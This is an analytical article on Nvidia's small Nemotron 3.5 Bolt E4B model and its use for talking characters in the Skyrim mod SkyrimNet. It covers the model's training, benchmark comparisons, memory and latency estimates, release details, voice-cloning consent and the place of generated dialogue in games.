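If three of the eight answers call the right tool and earn 1 point each, while the other five earn 0, the average is 0.375. The three each have an advantage of 0.625, and training makes answers like them more likely. The five each have an advantage of −0.375, and answers like them become less likely.

The listed exercise closest to role-play was instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages. In Skyrim, the system prompt might describe a blacksmith who has never heard of a computer, and a player might ask him for a Python script. The training rewards replies that stick to the system prompt. A model that learns this should also be better at staying in character, though its characters may not be more interesting.

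Reasoning improves many answers, but a player has to wait for it. Nvidia therefore used every training example both with and without reasoning, and each batch had twice as many samples without it. Answers grew longer during training, so Nvidia penalized those that were long compared with others in their group and alternated between strict and loose limits, which kept the answers short while improving accuracy.

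Nvidia also tried training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, as it had with Bolt 74B. The model became better at using tools and needed fewer reinforcement learning steps, but its conversation became worse and wordier, so Nvidia dropped the idea. That seems the right choice for game characters, because players will mind a failed errand less than long-winded dialogue.

### The 21 benchmarks

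*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* compares the model with Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and Nvidia's previous small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Nvidia ran each benchmark 2 to 16 times, aiming to keep random variation to one or two points. Larger language models judged many of the answers. The table gives the average score in each group. Reasoning was on for all but three of the tests.

| Group | Tests | Bolt E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Nano 4B |
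|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 64.5 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 37.4 |
| Tool use over several turns | 4 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 44.0 |
| Following instructions | 5 | 60.3 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| Handling long contexts | 4 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 52.2 |
| Keeping to the facts supplied | 3 | 61.1 | 57.8 | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| All | 21 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 44.8 |

Bolt E4B came first on 15 of the 21 tests. It trailed by the most on Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, scoring 55.1 to Qwen3.5's 75.1.

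Nvidia (2026) says on its release page that quality on key benchmarks is about 40% higher than the previous model's. The table supports this as a relative figure, with the score rising from 44.8 to 63.9, a gain of 19 points or 43%. But Gemma 4 E4B already scored 13 points higher than the old model before Nvidia trained it, so about 70% of the improvement came from switching to Google's model and 30% from Nvidia's own work.

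Nvidia also says the model outputs "up to ~80% fewer tokens vs peers", a figure that refers to the most favourable comparison. Bolt produced the fewest tokens on average in both modes. The saving is probably smaller for a game character with reasoning off, because reasoning usually accounts for most of the excess text.

Some of the tests are Nvidia's own, including the one for brevity. Two of the benchmarks in the comparison, SysBench and InverseIFEval, share their names with training sources. Nvidia may have used different questions for training, but a lead on those two tests is weaker evidence.

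A game character will usually have to answer without reasoning. These are the scores in that mode on the tests closest to what SkyrimNet needs:

| Test | Bolt E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleBench (speaking in a character's style) | 67.1 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| RoleMRC (keeping to a role) | 77.2 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 39.4 | 41.2 | 32.9 |
| MultiChallenge (consistency over several turns) | 48.8 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
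| IHEval (system prompt against user) | 66.9 | 53.0 | 34.3 |
| LongMemEval (recalling past conversations) | 60.2 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| ToolSandbox (tools in a changing situation) | 61.5 | 35.7 | 52.2 |
| When2Call (whether to use a tool, ask or decline) | 51.3 | 54.8 | 46.0 |

The training seems to have worked best on the skills Nvidia targeted. Bolt is much better than Gemma at obeying the system prompt and using tools, but slightly worse at emotional understanding and worse at recalling earlier conversations. It still gives the wrong answer about a third of the time when a player's request conflicts with the system prompt.

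A ten-point difference on RoleBench may mean little. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed answer from Gemma, so Gemma itself should win about half the time, and it does. But a 4-bit version of Gemma won 60.5% of its comparisons, and compression should not make a model better at role-play.

Players will mostly use the 4-bit version of Bolt. Before rounding the parameters, Nvidia ran about a million tokens of training conversations through the model to find which parameters mattered most, then protected those. This kept the average score at 63.6, compared with 61.0 for ordinary 4-bit rounding. Bolt's average is still nearly 6 points higher than that of the 4-bit version of either Gemma or Qwen, but it scores highest on only 11 of the 21 tests and on none of the four for tool use.

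### Memory beside the game

Bolt E4B is one of several models that a talking character needs. The following estimate is for an RTX Spark laptop that runs all of them locally. The first row is based on Nvidia's target, and the second on the size of the draft model, which has 360 million parameters at 16 bits. The other rows are rough figures.

| Part | Memory |
|---|---|
| Bolt E4B | 4 GB |
| Draft model for faster output | 0.7 GB |
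| Speech recognition | 1 GB |
| Speech generation | 2 to 3 GB |
| Skyrim with other mods | 8 to 12 GB |
| Windows and background programs | 5 GB |
| Total | 21 to 26 GB |

A 24 GB laptop can handle this only with a modest set of other mods, while 32 GB should be comfortable. On a graphics card with 8 GB, the AI models alone would use nearly all the memory, which helps explain why SkyrimNet lets players generate speech on a rented cloud machine.

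### The wait for an answer

The delay between the end of the player's question and the start of the reply is roughly:

delay = speech recognition + (prompt tokens ÷ reading speed) + (tokens in first sentence ÷ writing speed) + start of speech

The estimate counts only the first sentence of the reply, because the character can begin speaking while the model writes the rest. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* gives a writing speed of 124 tokens per second for code on RTX Spark, so the estimate uses a more cautious 100 for conversation. It also assumes a prompt of 3,000 tokens, a reading speed of 5,000 tokens per second, a first sentence of 20 tokens, and 0.3 seconds each for speech recognition and for the start of speech. The last column assumes that the game takes half of the graphics processor and that every step takes twice as long.

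| Step | Processor free | Game running |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the question | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Read the prompt | 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Write the first sentence | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Start speaking | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Total | 1.4 s | 2.8 s |

Nearly three seconds is a long pause in a conversation. Reasoning would make it much longer, since 300 reasoning tokens add three seconds even when the processor has no other work. Reading the prompt is the slowest step, so a mod author can save more time by shortening the biography and memories than by asking for shorter replies. llama.cpp can also reuse its work on the beginning of a prompt if that part has not changed, so putting the biography first and the changing details last can save time.

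Cloud models are not necessarily faster. With prompts of about 3,000 tokens, Nvidia waited 2.4 seconds for the first token from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.0 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. These waits exclude speech recognition and generation. The cloud models wrote better answers, averaging 77.1 and 76.2 on six of the benchmarks, compared with 70.2 for the 4-bit Bolt.

Skyrim may also stutter if the model takes over the processor for the 0.6 seconds needed to read the prompt, which is 36 frames at 60 frames per second. The setting Rastogi describes for dividing the processor might help if it also applies to llama.cpp.

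Like Bolt 74B, Bolt E4B comes with a draft model. In its summary, Nvidia advertises output 1.21 times as fast as Gemma's when Gemma uses Google's own draft model. That figure comes from a GeForce RTX 5070, and on RTX Spark the advantage is only 5%. The test used a 16-bit draft model that reads 2.06 GB from memory on each pass. A 4-bit version reads 0.58 GB and made output 13% faster than the 16-bit one on a DGX Spark, so output on RTX Spark may eventually get a little faster.

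### Nvidia's earlier characters

Nvidia has been working on AI characters since 2023 through ACE, a set of models and tools for speech, animation and dialogue. At the Gamescom trade fair in 2024, it demonstrated Nemotron-Mini 4B, its first small language model for these characters, in the robot combat game Mecha BREAK. A year later, Nvidia added Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model to ACE. GamesBeat's *Nvidia ACE adds open source software for on-device AI NPCs* reports that the same update improved the scheduling of AI and graphics on one processor, a problem that Skyrim players now face.

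ACE is for studios, which have to build it into their games. SkyrimNet lets Nvidia reach players of a popular game without waiting for a studio. But SkyrimNet's developers have to work around a game from 2011, and a language model outside the game may not benefit from ACE's scheduling.

### From announcement to release

On 13 October, Nvidia promised Bolt E4B for 23 October and named SkyrimNet as a place to try it. Three days later, Rezende wrote that the model "will be tested" in SkyrimNet from 23 October. That wording is more cautious than some of the headlines and describes something some way short of a finished feature.

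Nvidia released the model on the promised day. Anyone could download the 4-bit and 16-bit versions with their draft models, or try the model free on Nvidia's servers. Unsloth offers its own compressed version under the same permissive license as Bolt 74B. The model also runs on GeForce cards and Jetson, Nvidia's small computers for robots, so it doesn't require RTX Spark.

A Skyrim player can start the model in llama.cpp and connect SkyrimNet to it through the mod's control page. On RTX Spark, Windows has to translate both Skyrim and SkyrimNet because they are x86 programs. llama.cpp runs natively outside the game, but SkyrimNet's own speech recognition would have to access the graphics processor from inside the translated program. If that fails, the player can use a second version of SkyrimNet that doesn't depend on CUDA.

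Nvidia's release page shows another test with "a blacksmith trader NPC". The blacksmith checks that the player has paid, looks up the recipe, collects the ingredients, makes the item and hands it over, using a separate tool for each step. The technical report calls such live tests qualitative and gives no success rate. A short recording can show that the model is able to complete the sequence, but players also need to know how often it fails, for example by taking payment without handing over the item.

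No detailed reports from people using Bolt E4B in SkyrimNet seem to have appeared by early December. The mod had 256 stars on GitHub when SourcePulse counted them, but its supporters have mostly used other models, often much larger ones in the cloud.

### Inconsistent characters

PC Gamer's *This Skyrim mod that makes NPCs AI chatterboxes* says several years of AI experiments in Skyrim have had "varying results". A character may contradict what it said an hour earlier, invent a brother it does not have, or discuss the modern world. Larger models make these mistakes less often, but a model that runs alongside a game has to be small.

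Modders have tried to solve this in two ways. SkyrimNet puts memories and facts about the game's world in the prompt. This helps only if the search finds the right memory and the model uses it, and Bolt's weak result on past conversations is a concern. Other modders train the model itself. VoxelSparrow's *tamriel-actor 7B* is tuned on the lore of Skyrim's world for Mantella, an older mod of the same kind. Its characters are supposed to be confused by questions about anything modern. The license allows modders to train Bolt E4B the same way, and the result might suit Skyrim better than Nvidia's general model.

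### Delay

UploadVR's *Playing Skyrim VR With ChatGPT Powering NPC Conversations* had already raised the objection about delay. It praised Mantella but reported "noticeable latency" with a cloud model writing the replies. Mantella's *Bring Skyrim & Fallout 4 NPCs to life with AI* now also lists local models as an option.

SkyrimNet's developers say that running inside the game makes responses faster. SourcePulse calls the responses "near-immediate", but that describes only the mod's own processing. The models also take time to run, so near-immediate responses are unlikely on a laptop that is also rendering the game. Having characters start speaking before the full reply is ready probably reduces the delay more than anything else.

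### Cloned voices

SkyrimNet can generate speech with XTTS, which imitates a voice from a short recording. To make the blacksmith sound the same in generated and original lines, the software needs samples of the original actor's voice. That actor agreed to record a script but had no say in what players later make the character say. In 2023, voice actors protested publicly after modders used imitations of their voices, in some cases for pornographic scenes.

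The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent for digital replicas in its 2025 video game agreement, but these bind only the companies that signed it, not hobbyists. Players can upload other voices to SkyrimNet or choose a generic one, which avoids the consent problem if the new voice's owner has agreed. But the character's voice then changes whenever it switches from a recorded line to a generated one, so many players will be tempted to use an imitation of the original actor. Nvidia's model produces only text, so it does not determine which voice is used.

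### Written dialogue

A writer gives a character a line for a reason, such as to plant a clue, prepare a betrayal or set up a later joke, whereas a language model produces a plausible reply to the last thing the player said. It can do this for hours, so a game may end up with a town full of people who talk a lot but have nothing in particular to say.

SkyrimNet's limitation is also a partial answer to this. Its conversations are separate from the quest dialogue, so the original lines are all still in the game, and the mod is optional. SourcePulse reports that the developers plan to join the two systems. That would let a character discuss a quest sensibly, but also give the model more chances to reveal a secret early or contradict the plot.

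Using generated dialogue is a harder choice for a studio than for a modder. A studio can test every written line before release, but generated dialogue differs for each player, and the studio is responsible for all of it. A reasonable compromise would be to write the important scenes and let the model handle small talk, prices and directions. Bolt E4B's short replies and tool use are most useful there, and a mistake does little harm to the story.
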